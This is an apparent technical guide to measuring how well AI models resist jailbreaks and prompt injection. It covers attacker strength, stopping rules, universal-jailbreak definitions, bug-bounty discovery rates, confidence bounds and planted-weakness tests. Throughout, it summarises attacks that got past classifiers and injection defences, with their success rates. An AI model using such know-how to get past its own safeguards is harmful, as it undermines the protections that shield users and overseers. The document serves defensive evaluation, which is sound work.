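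The curve is most useful as a reason to distrust old results. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%, lower than any of the closed reasoning models it faced, so the low success rates against them partly reflect a weak attacker. When a much more capable open model appears, the evaluator should repeat the test with it. It also helps to run the same attack with small, medium and large attacker models, because if success is still rising with the attacker's ability, the largest model's result is probably well below what a better attacker could achieve.

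The judge's ability also matters, mainly when only one attempt counts. Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker in PAIR fixed and changed the judge that ranked its prompts. The share of requests on which at least one of 25 prompts worked stayed about the same, but the top-ranked prompt succeeded more often with more capable judges.

### How the defender's costs grow with size

The defender's effort matters when comparing models of different sizes. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) asked how much compute it takes to train a model until attacks succeed no more than 10% of the time. Canale registered the analysis before examining the outcomes. It used public data from Howe and colleagues on eight Pythia models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The models were classifiers, and the main task was detecting spam. Each round of training used GCG to attack 200 examples,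 then trained the model on a mixture of clean and attacked examples.

All 16 runs reached the target. If $M$ is the number of parameters, the defence compute required grew as

$$B \propto M^{0.60}$$

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much defence compute. Pretraining compute grew in proportion to size, so defence took a shrinking share of it, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. On three other tasks the estimated exponents were between 0.35 and 0.49, although one of these results was too uncertain to classify under the registered rule.

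This is encouraging for defenders, but it is weak evidence about modern assistants. The largest model is tiny by current standards, and sorting spam is very different from refusing harmful requests in conversation. The study used GCG attacks for both training and testing, so it doesn't show how the models would resist other attacks. The number of training rounds also varied with model size, from 60 for the smallest model to five for the largest. For the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, the estimated exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. With a weaker kind of adversarial training, no model of any size reached the target, and Canale could not estimate an exponent.

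The result also comes from an attack fixed at 128 GCG iterations. Canale warns that a fixed attacker may find a smaller share of failures as models get stronger, which would make large models look easier to defend than they are. Canale proposes repeating the measurement with an attacker whose size or compute grows with the defender's. An evaluator comparing a small model with a large one should do the same and report results for both the fixed and the growing attack budget.

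### When to stop

Like the rules for abandoning a failed training run, the rule for ending an attack has to be in place before the attack begins. A reasonable one is:

1. Set a maximum budget based on what the adversary in the threat model could spend.
2. Measure success each time the budget doubles, using requests set aside for this purpose.
3. Consider stopping early only if two doublings in a row each add less than a chosen amount, such as 2 percentage points, and the attacker is still producing varied attacks.
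4. Run a different kind of attacker on the requests that haven't broken. If it succeeds on any of them, continue with that attacker.
5. If the maximum budget runs out while success is still rising, report the last figure and the slope of the curve.

The threshold in the third step depends on how far the evaluator's budget falls short of the adversary's. Suppose 60% of requests remain unbroken and $\alpha$ is 0.05. Doubling the attempts adds only about 2 points, which looks almost flat on a graph, but an adversary with 1,000 times as many attempts would gain 17 or 18. An evaluator with a much smaller budget than the adversary should choose a lower threshold or continue to the maximum.

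Any stopping rule that depends on interim results can bias the final figure, so the evaluator should measure the finished attacker again on new requests. For example, Tava's three co-training runs ended when the attacks had lost a set amount of variety, and the published intervals aren't adjusted for this rule.

The fourth step is needed because a flat curve may only show that the attacker is stuck. For example, GPT-5.5's plateau on the ten data-leak tasks reflected its own limits, since GPT-Red got past it against the same agent. SABER's extension has the same ambiguity because the share $\pi$ of requests that never break depends on the attacker, defender and judge together, and a single attacker's results can't show which of them is responsible.

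The second attack takes fairly little effort if it is tested only on the requests the first attacker failed to break. If the first attacker levels off after breaking 30 of 100 requests and a different one breaks 14 of the other 70, the defender is vulnerable on at least 44 at the combined budget of both attackers. If the second attacker breaks none of the 70, the evaluator should check that it can break some of the original 30 before treating its failure as evidence of robustness.

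## Average success or one attack that works on everything

Two attackers that together get a model to answer 44 of 100 requests may each succeed on far fewer alone. This matters less to someone who wants a single answer and can use whichever attack works for it than to someone attempting a complex project, who may need one method that works on almost every question. The evaluator should summarise the same results differently for these two adversaries.

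### Four summaries of the same results

As before, $s(a,x)$ is the probability that attack $a$ succeeds on request $x$. Here there are $K$ requests, and an attack is a strategy that an adversary can apply to any request. The summaries below take averages, maxima and minima of these probabilities in different orders.

| Summary | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored average | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_x \max_a s(a,x)$ | Average success when the adversary uses the best attack for each request |
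| Single-attack average | $\max_a \frac{1}{K}\sum_x s(a,x)$ | Average success of the best single attack |
| Single-attack minimum | $\max_a \min_x s(a,x)$ | The highest success rate that one attack reaches on every request |
| Worst request | $\max_x \max_a s(a,x)$ | Success on the request that the defender handles worst |

The tailored average is the worst-case vulnerability $V(D)$ if all requests are equally likely and the attacks include everything the threat model allows.

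The first three always come in the same order:

$$\max_a \min_x s(a,x) \;\le\; \max_a \frac{1}{K}\sum_x s(a,x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_x \max_a s(a,x)$$

To prove the left-hand inequality, take the attack with the highest minimum. Its average is at least as high as its minimum, and the best single-attack average is at least as high as that. For the right-hand inequality, take the attack with the best average. On each request it does no better than the best attack for that request, so its average can't exceed the tailored average. The worst-request figure is at least as high as all three, because an average can't exceed its largest term. The difference between the best single-attack average and the tailored average resembles the amortization gap, but a trained attacker can read the request and adapt, so it may lose less than a fixed strategy does.

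The summaries can differ greatly. Suppose each of four attacks always works on one request and never on the others.

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Attack D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The tailored average and the worst-request figure are both 100%, the single-attack average is 25%, and the single-attack minimum is 0. One evaluator could truthfully report that every request can be broken, and another that no single attack works on more than a quarter of them.

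Now suppose attack A works on the first three requests.

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attack B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Attack D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The single-attack average rises to 75%, while the tailored average stays at 100% and the single-attack minimum stays at 0. Attack A is a universal jailbreak if the definition requires success on more than half of the requests, but no attack on this defender qualifies if it requires success on more than three quarters or all of them.

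It also matters what counts as one attack. In the first grid, a program that tries A, B, C and D in turn breaks every request within four attempts, so it is universal if each request gets four attempts. A program that picks one of the four at random and tries it once succeeds 25% of the time on every request, which raises the single-attack minimum from 0 to 25%. Anyone who claims that a defender has no universal jailbreak therefore needs to state how many attempts each request gets and whether the adversary may combine attacks. Trying attacks in turn works only if the adversary can tell when an answer is right.

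The summaries also depend on the number of requests. Adding a request cannot raise the single-attack minimum or lower the worst-request figure. An evaluator who tests an attack on three questions is much more likely to find it universal than one who tests it on a hundred.

### Which harms call for which summary

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that reliably gets past safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. Their main concern is a non-expert trying to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The attack has to be reliable because such a person can't check the answers, and it has to work for nearly all of the many steps in the process. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about red-teaming at the UK government's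 AI Security Institute, similarly distinguishes universal jailbreaks from one-off toxic replies.

If a project needs every answer, the single-attack minimum is an upper limit on the chance that one attack gets them all in one pass, because that chance can't exceed the attack's chance of getting the hardest answer. It may be much lower. An attack that works 90% of the time on each of ten questions, independently, gets all ten only 35% of the time. An adversary who can retry or switch attacks will do better.

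Sharma and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple model of a process in which every step has to succeed. A step succeeds 95% of the time if the model's answer is as detailed as that of a model without safeguards, and 50% of the time if it has half the detail. Based on the best participant in their contest, they assume that an attacker facing the safeguards gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest. The average chance per step is then

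$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from $0.95^{50}$, or 7.7%, to $0.77^{50}$, or about two in a million. Over five steps, it falls only from 77% to 27%. If the model is right, imperfect safeguards therefore protect much more against long processes than short ones. In the model, the steps are independent and equally hard, and nobody can recover from a bad answer by asking again. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications and present the model only as an illustration.

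Other harms need only one success. If an agent leaks a company's master password, it doesn't matter that the same attack fails on every other secret, so the worst-request figure is the relevant one. A draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, which Anthropic published in July 2026, allows for both kinds of harm. Its four criteria are the jailbreak's breadth, how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily they could find it. But a single output that is severe enough, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, can raise the rating even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

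In June 2026, a narrow jailbreak led the US government to place export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government had learned that Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, and that the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended both models for all users, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic classes the jailbreaks reported up to then as minor and says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

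The tailored average suits cases where many people each want a different answer. Franco (2026) used four families of attacks on Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, covering 7,826 harmful requests, with three judge models confirming the successes. Franco concludes that sustained automated attacks can still reliably break even the most thoroughly tested models. That same month, Anthropic wrote that no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 was known. Both statements can be true, because attacks that each work on only a few requests can together succeed on many.

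### Anthropic's contest to find a universal jailbreak

Constitutional Classifiers are models that check a language model's inputs and outputs and block whatever they classify as harmful. They learn from synthetic examples based on a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Sharma and colleagues used them to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet and invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, offering up to $15,000 per report.

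Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each question, a language model wrote a rubric listing the key information in answers from a model without safeguards. A reply passed if it scored at least half the average score of those answers.

About 183 people took an active part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the participants' 113 reports passed on all ten questions. But nine reports passed on more than six, so under a majority threshold the contest would have produced at least nine universal jailbreaks. When the answers had to match the detail of the model without safeguards, no report passed on more than five questions. Sharma and colleagues also pooled each participant's reports, since a real adversary could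 combine attacks. The best participant then passed on six questions at that level of detail.

Only four reports passed the hardest of the ten questions, while more than 30 passed the easiest. Success under a rule that requires all ten answers therefore depends mostly on the hardest few questions, and the result means little if real adversaries wouldn't need those answers. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would have to answer to make progress.

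One report at first appeared to contain answers to every question. Sharma and colleagues excluded it because it relied on an error in how they had deployed the classifiers, which let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. Excluding it is reasonable for judging the classifiers alone, but the report should count if the defender is the whole system. The highest-scoring reports also mostly relied on weaknesses in the grading, so the grading may have made the defence look weaker than it was. The system was far from usable, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

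### High-risk vulnerabilities and universal jailbreaks

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four later systems in a similar way, with eight target questions. The oldest has separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. The exchange classifier reads each reply together with the prompt that led to it. The two-stage system screens everything with a classifier that takes little compute and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. The final system works in the same way, but its first stage reads the guarded model's internal activations, which adds almost no computation.

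A reply again passed if it earned at least half the rubric score that a model without safeguards earned. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it passes on more than five of the eight questions. When they claim that the final system has no known universal jailbreak, they mean that no known attack passes on all eight.

Elsewhere, though, the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. By that definition, any high-risk vulnerability that works consistently is a universal jailbreak, including the one a participant found in the final system. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by publishing how many questions each attack worked on, which lets readers apply their own threshold without seeing the attacks.

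### How much the discovery rates show

Cunningham and colleagues mainly compare the systems by their discovery rate, the number of high-risk vulnerabilities divided by the number of queries participants sent. The 95% intervals in the table are calculated from their counts.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Passed on all eight | Discoveries per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
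| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 1.87 | 1.00 to 3.20 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.11 to 3.20 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.29 to 2.05 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.01 to 2.81 |

If discoveries happen independently and at a constant rate per query, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is $\lambda$, the probability of exactly $k$ discoveries is

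$$\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

The lower end of the interval is the $\lambda$ at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the $\lambda$ at which a count at least as low would. The interval runs from 6.9 to 22.2 for 13 discoveries and from 0.24 to 7.2 for 2. Dividing these endpoints by the number of queries gives the last column.

The exchange classifier's discovery rate is less than half that of the separate classifiers, but the two intervals overlap almost completely. Although overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, luck could easily explain this one. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries sent to the two systems, or 24.5%. If the systems were equally vulnerable, each of the 15 discoveries would have a 24.5% chance of being in the exchange classifier, and two or fewer would be there about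 25% of the time. Even the final system's single discovery, compared with 13 for the oldest system, would occur about 15% of the time if the rates were equal.

These calculations probably understate the uncertainty, because one skilled participant can find several vulnerabilities and queries from the same person aren't independent. For attacks that passed on all eight questions, the two rates are closer still, at 0.58 per 100,000 queries for the separate classifiers and 0.44 for the exchange classifier.

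Anthropic also changed the rules before the tests of the two-stage and final systems. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants the old questions and rubrics to practise on. It also paid more for universal attacks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Participants then had less reason to submit an attack that worked on six questions, which could have reduced the number of high-risk vulnerabilities without any change in the defence, but the practice material may have made participants more effective. Comparisons are therefore most reliable between the two older systems or between the two newer ones.

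The newer classifiers may still be better. The final system refused only 0.05% of real traffic in a month of testing, so it didn't achieve its low discovery rate by refusing most requests. But the counts are too small to show how much more robust it is.

### What discovery times leave out

The four attacks that passed on all eight questions against the separate classifiers took an average of 27 hours to find. The one that did so against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. These times are self-reported, and a single attack is weak evidence of the typical time.

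An average over successful attacks also leaves out everyone who tried and failed. The only high-risk vulnerability in the final system took its finder 30 hours, but participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total attacking that system. An adversary as skilled as that finder might need about 30 hours. For a typical participant, 1,736 hours per discovery is a better estimate, though it again rests on only one discovery.

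The total hours also put an upper bound on the rate at which participants could find universal jailbreaks of the final system. If they find them at a constant rate of $r$ per hour, the chance of finding none in $T$ hours is $e^{-rT}$, which drops below 5% once $r$ exceeds about $3/T$. Finding none in $T = 1{,}736$ hours therefore rules out rates above about one per 580 hours at 95% confidence. The contest is still consistent with a universal jailbreak that fifteen similar people, each working 40 hours a week, could expect to find in about a week.

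Participants sent the two-stage system 569,000 queries without finding an attack that passed on all eight questions. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. The final system received about a third as many queries, and Cunningham and colleagues don't report a result from outside experts for it.

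### Recent reports from governments and developers

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It compares two models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours to develop a new attack on the second. Biological misuse was one of the best-defended domains, and most other kinds of harmful request were much easier to jailbreak. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

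The Decoder reported that the institute later tested GPT-5.5 and took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure comes from one expert team, so it shows that skilled people could find such an attack but is weaker evidence of how long others would take.

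FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the effort as the dollar cost of finding a universal attack, which it defines as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It searches with a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreaking techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that it cost $58 to find an attack on Grok 4.5 that was universal in every domain tested. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost at about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

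These prices are useful for comparing models because every model faced the same attacks under the same conditions, but they are less useful for estimating what a determined adversary would have to spend. FAR.AI's main figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort, and for some models, jailbreaking expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and it warns that finding no universal jailbreak in its tests doesn't certify a model as secure.

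Developers can search for much longer. OpenAI reported spending over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Even at an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, that would cost over $700,000, more than 50 times FAR.AI's $14,000.

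## Stating what the estimate proves

A search ends with a count of successes in a limited number of attempts, however long it runs. The evaluator then has to work out what this count implies about untested attackers.

### Why a valid measurement is a lower bound

By definition, no allowed attacker $A$ has a true success rate above the worst-case vulnerability $V(D)$. But the evaluator sees only a finite number of results, not the true rate. Standard statistical methods turn those results into a lower limit $L$ that exceeds the attacker's true rate in at most 5% of tests. Whenever $L$ is no higher than the true rate, it is also no higher than $V(D)$, so

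$$\Pr[L \le V(D)] \;\ge\; \Pr[L \le \text{ASR}(A,D)] \;\ge\; 0.95$$

For example, if an attacker breaks 60 of 200 randomly chosen requests, $L$ is about 25%, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the defender's worst-case vulnerability on such requests is at least that high. This is true even if the attacker was poor, because the best possible attacker would succeed at least as often.

The argument fails if the judge counts harmless replies as successes or if the attacks fall outside the threat model. For example, a 40% success rate for an attacker who can write the beginning of the defender's answer is not a lower bound on the success rate of attackers who can't.

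Finally, an evaluator who picks the best of several attackers has to test that attacker again on new requests. Suppose 20 attackers each have a true success rate of 10%, and the evaluator tests each on a different random set of 50 requests. The best result will average about 18.5% by luck.

### Where the shortfall comes from

The measured rate $\hat p$ usually falls short of $V(D)$. For a trained attacker, the shortfall has three parts:

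$$V(D) - \hat p = \underbrace{G}_{\text{amortization gap}} + \underbrace{e_T}_{\text{training shortfall}} + \underbrace{\text{ASR}(A,D) - \hat p}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

As before, the amortization gap $G$ is what the attacker loses by using one policy for every request, and $e_T$ is how far its training fell short of the best such policy. Together they make up the search gap, which is never negative, whereas sampling error can be positive or negative. A per-request search has no amortization gap, so its search gap is how far it falls short of the best attack on each request.

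Suppose the worst-case vulnerability is 70%, the best single policy would succeed on 60% of requests, the trained attacker succeeds on 35%, and a test on 100 requests happens to give 32%. The test result is 38 points below the worst case. Of these, 10 points separate the worst case from the best policy, 25 separate the best policy from the trained attacker, and 3 are sampling error. Testing 10,000 requests would remove most of the sampling error but would not reduce the other two gaps. A confidence interval covers only sampling error, so a narrow one can make a poor estimate of vulnerability look precise.

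### No successes in 3,000 trials

Suppose an attacker makes 3,000 independent attempts and none succeeds. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{3000}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds

$$1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.1\%$$

The 95% upper limit on this attacker's success rate is therefore about 0.1% per attempt. (For $n$ attempts without a success, the limit is approximately $3/n$.) Even at that rate, 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

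The limit doesn't apply to any other attacker, such as the search that broke GPT-5 Mini after a fixed template had failed every time.

It also matters how the attempts are divided among requests. If the attacker made 30 attempts on each of 100 requests, and $p_i$ is its success rate on request $i$, the chance of no successes is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{100}(1-p_i)^{30} \;\le\; e^{-30\sum_i p_i} = e^{-3000\,\bar p}$$

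where $\bar p$ is the average success rate on those 100 requests. The 0.1% limit therefore still applies to that average, but not to new requests. If 2% of all requests always broke the defender, a random sample of 100 would include none of them 13% of the time. For new requests, the upper limit is about 3%, because the evaluator has sampled only 100.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) reports that none of 84 attacks in a web-navigation test achieved its full goal against a model trained to resist prompt injections. If the attacks were independent, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate would be about 3.5%. But the 84 attacks combine 42 attack goals with only two user tasks, so the test could easily miss a weakness that appears only with other tasks.

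Missed successes matter more here than false positives because they make the upper limit too low. If the judge detects only half of the harmful replies, the limit after 3,000 attempts should be 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

### The figures for Meta-SecAlign

Meta-SecAlign shows how far a lower bound can rise. The method places untrusted text in its own message type and adds a stray instruction to the beginning or end of that text. It then trains the model to prefer answering the user's request over answering the stray instruction. The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter version, with the first two rows from the developers, the third from Nasr and colleagues, the fourth from Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, and the last two from *Claudini*.

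| Attack | Test | What the attacker saw | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 949 AgentDojo pairs of user task and attack goal | Nothing | 1.9% |
| GCG | 208 AlpacaFarm instructions | Model weights | 47.1% |
| Evolutionary search | 80 AgentDojo pairs | The agent's output | 96% |
| AutoInject | 32 difficult AgentDojo pairs | Whether the attack and the user's task succeeded | 21.88% |
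| Best tuned gradient attack | 50 AlpacaFarm instructions | Model weights | 82% |
| Agent-designed gradient attacks | 50 AlpacaFarm instructions | Model weights | 100% |

These figures come from different tasks, so they don't form a single series. In AgentDojo, the attacker has to make an agent take a harmful action, often with exact details such as an account number. In the AlpacaFarm tests, the attacker only has to make the model output the word "Hacked".

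The AgentDojo tests also differ. Nasr and colleagues left out the banking tasks, while Chen, Zhang and Tramèr chose the hardest tasks in every category, including banking. Without any attack, the agent completed only 37.5% of the user tasks in that harder set. An agent that struggles with difficult tasks may also fail to carry out a difficult attack.

The attackers had different resources too. The evolutionary search used a large model to write entire injections, while AutoInject used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to add at most 30 tokens to a fixed template. The evolutionary search could also make about three times as many queries per pair.

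AutoInject's 21.88% success rate is 7 successes in 32, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.0% to 38.8%. This later result doesn't weaken the 96% result, because a less successful attack can't reduce a lower bound that a better one has established. The 96% result implies a success rate of at least about 90% for pairs like the 80 tested, given the same access and number of queries.

The three results for gradient attacks are the most comparable, although their requests and computing budgets differed. All three used the 70-billion-parameter model, the same target word and a 20-token suffix, and the success rate rose from 47.1% to 82% and then to 100%. *Claudini* allowed $10^{18}$ operations per attack, enough for about 71,000 passes through the model at 100 tokens each, whereas GCG could evaluate up to 256,000 candidates. Better optimization therefore probably explains more of the increase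 than extra computation does. The 100% result comes from 50 successes in 50 attempts, so the 95% lower confidence limit on that success rate is about 94%.

Estimates of vulnerability vary just as much for the 8-billion-parameter version, which is a different defender. On one set of questions about long documents, Yin and colleagues found that RL-Hammer succeeded in 1% of attempts and PISmith in 61%, although both started from the same model and training data. Adding two more kinds of training example raised PISmith's average success rate across all 13 benchmarks from 87% to 99%.

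By contrast, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports an average success rate of only 5% for six adaptive attacks on AgentDojo. The same attacks averaged about 14% against the undefended model, so either the attacks were weak or the small model was bad at carrying them out. Yin and colleagues excluded the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign from their AgentDojo tests because it performed too poorly on ordinary agent tasks. The average also understates the lower bound on exploitability, which depends on the most successful attack.

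The choice of requests can matter as much as the choice of attack. *LocalAlign* (2026) found that Meta-SecAlign's training reduced attack success on AlpacaFarm from 92.3% to 2.4%. But simple attacks without optimization succeeded more than 40% of the time on several datasets unlike the training data.

Meta-SecAlign's developers now acknowledge that it remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

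### What an upper bound would take

An upper bound on worst-case vulnerability has to cover every allowed attacker, including those nobody has thought of. One way to get such a bound is to try every attack. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so an evaluator could test every one-token suffix. But there are about $10^{102}$ suffixes of 20 tokens, far too many to test.

Another option is certification, a mathematical proof that no change of a specified kind can make the defence fail. Suppose a filter uses a design called erase-and-check, which blocks a prompt if it detects harm in the full text or in any version with up to 20 tokens removed from the end. If an attacker adds a suffix of at most 20 tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The filter therefore blocks every such attack if it detects harm in the original request. If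 it detects harm in 95 of 100 original requests, attacks of this kind can succeed on at most 5 of the 100.

The proof doesn't cover longer suffixes, paraphrases or requests spread over several messages. The extra checks also produce more false alarms. If each of the 21 versions of a harmless prompt had an independent 1% chance of triggering the filter, it would block 19% of harmless prompts.

Any such guarantee holds only under its assumptions. MELON's developers called it a "provable defense" in their paper's title, but Nasr and colleagues broke it in most of their tests.

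A third way is to design the system so that the harmful action is impossible. In a plan-then-execute system, such as CaMeL or IPIGuard, the agent fixes its sequence of actions before it reads any untrusted text. If the plan doesn't include sending an email, an injection can't add that step. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out of their tests because attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

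Fixing an agent's actions doesn't by itself protect the information those actions use. If the plan is to read an invoice and pay the account listed there, a false account number could still divert the money. Many useful tasks also require an agent to decide what to do next after reading something. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr argue that plan-then-execute systems give up the flexibility that makes agents useful.

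A model's cautious habits don't guarantee that new attacks will fail. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr found that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting. AgentDojo is designed for agents that act immediately, so the attacks failed, but a different attack might persuade the model not to ask. Software that blocks every payment until the user approves it would guarantee protection, but only against unapproved payments.

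### Comparing two defenders

Suppose the best attacks found succeed on 10% of requests against defender 1 and 30% against defender 2. Defender 1 looks safer, but its true vulnerability could be 80% and defender 2's could be 35%. Both measurements would still be valid lower bounds. To show that defender 1 is safer, an evaluator needs an upper bound $U$ on its vulnerability that is below the lower bound on the other's:

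$$V(D_1) \le U(D_1) < L(D_2) \le V(D_2)$$

Without an upper bound on exploitability, a comparison of two defenders is only as reliable as the evidence that the attacker works equally well on both. The evaluator should use the same requests, judge and attack budget for both, and put any extra effort into attacking the defender that looks safer.

*CounterSteer* (2026), which proposes a defence that adjusts a model's internal activations, applies the same optimizer to several defences. It runs six rounds of optimization on 36 combinations of task category, attack goal and injection point, chosen in advance. The table shows some of the average success rates.

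| Defence | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 73.0% |
| CounterSteer | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| AGRI | 14.3% | 41.1% |
| PIGuard | 16.6% | 36.0% |
| PromptGuard-2 | 52.7% | 67.0% |

This comparison is much fairer than comparing figures from separate papers. We still can't use it to rank CounterSteer, AGRI and PIGuard on gpt-oss-20b, because their rates differ by about three points and a few more rounds could change the order. CounterSteer's lead on Qwen3-30B is large enough to be meaningful, although an attack designed for CounterSteer could reduce it.

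Equal budgets don't guarantee equally effective attacks. Against PromptGuard-2 on gpt-oss-20b, the optimizer's starting prompts already succeeded 49.9% of the time, and optimization added less than three percentage points. An evaluator should check whether the starting prompts suit some defences better than others.

A learned attacker can come closer to the best possible attack against some opponents than against others. In one version of their poker experiments, Timbers and colleagues trained attackers that won 99% of the possible winnings against random play but only 69% against a player that always calls. A difference that large could make the more exploitable of two defenders look less exploitable.

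*SecPO* (2026), a successor to Meta-SecAlign that adds adversarial training, reports that adaptive attacks succeed about a tenth as often, with little change in the model's usefulness. This is good evidence of progress against those attacks, but it doesn't show that worst-case vulnerability has fallen tenfold.

### Testing the attacker on planted weaknesses

An evaluator can test an attacker by adding a known weakness to a copy of the defender. For instance, the evaluator might fine-tune the copy to comply with 80% of harmful requests written as rhyming verse. Someone who doesn't know about the weakness then trains or runs the attacker against the copy. If the attacker succeeds on only 30% of requests, its search gap on the copy is at least 50 percentage points.

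Estimating an attacker's detection rate takes more than one planted weakness. If an attacker finds 16 of 20, its estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 94%. The weaknesses should vary in difficulty. A weakness that appears only when the prompt contains a particular rare word gives the attacker no partial successes to learn from, so it is much harder to find by small improvements than one that gets worse as the prompt becomes more formal.

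The random-token task in *Claudini* also had a known solution, but only one of the four agents, GPT-5.5, found it. The best optimizers by other measures came from agents that missed it.

Planted weaknesses are also useful for comparing two defenders. The evaluator can plant the same 20 weaknesses in a copy of each defender and run the same attacker against both copies. If the attacker finds 18 in one and 9 in the other, a low success rate against the second defender may only reflect that the attacker is less effective at finding weaknesses in it.

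A high detection rate for planted weaknesses makes a low attack success rate more reassuring, but it doesn't establish an upper bound on exploitability, since real weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones. Fine-tuning a copy of the model to plant a weakness may also change it in other ways, so the evaluator should confirm that the copy still behaves like the original on unrelated requests.

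### A model report

The following report uses invented figures to show how the parts fit together.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Defender | Version 3.2 of a text assistant, with its system prompt, filters and default sampling settings. The same system answers 96% of 500 benign requests helpfully. |
| Threat model | A user who sees only the replies, can revise the prompt after each one, and has 100 attempts per request. The user can't change the system prompt or begin the assistant's answer. |
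| Requests | 1,000 harmful requests from one stated source, divided at random: 400 for training, 100 for choosing an attacker and 500 for the final test. |
| Attackers | One model trained from an independent start, one trained from the developer's co-trained attacker, and one evolutionary search. |
| Budget | 60,000 defender queries per training run and up to 100 per test request. The evaluator also reports all attacker and judge computation. |
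| Judge | One model for training and another for the final test. Two people confirmed every success counted in the final test. |
| Seeds | Three per trained attacker. The independent start reached 9%, 11% and 22% with one attempt on the selection requests, and the co-trained start reached 6%, 7% and 10%. |
| Calibration | The chosen method found 17 of 20 planted weaknesses. |
| Curve | The chosen attacker broke 20% of test requests with one attempt, 33% with ten and 46% with 100. The last doubling added 3 points. |
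| Summary | 230 of 500 requests broken within 100 attempts, or 46%, with a 95% interval of 41.6% to 50.5%. No single fixed prompt strategy worked on more than 12%. |
| Permitted claim | With at least 95% confidence, an adversary within this threat model can obtain harmful answers to at least 41% of requests like these. |

The report doesn't show that the other 54% of requests are safe. The success rate was still rising when the budget ran out, and the difference between seeds suggests that another training run might find a stronger attack.

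If the chosen attacker had broken none of the 500 requests, and people had checked the unflagged replies for missed successes, the evaluator could claim that this attacker breaks at most 0.6% of such requests within 100 attempts. The evaluator could add that the attacker found 17 of 20 planted weaknesses, but could not claim that 0.6% is an upper limit on the defender's worst-case vulnerability.
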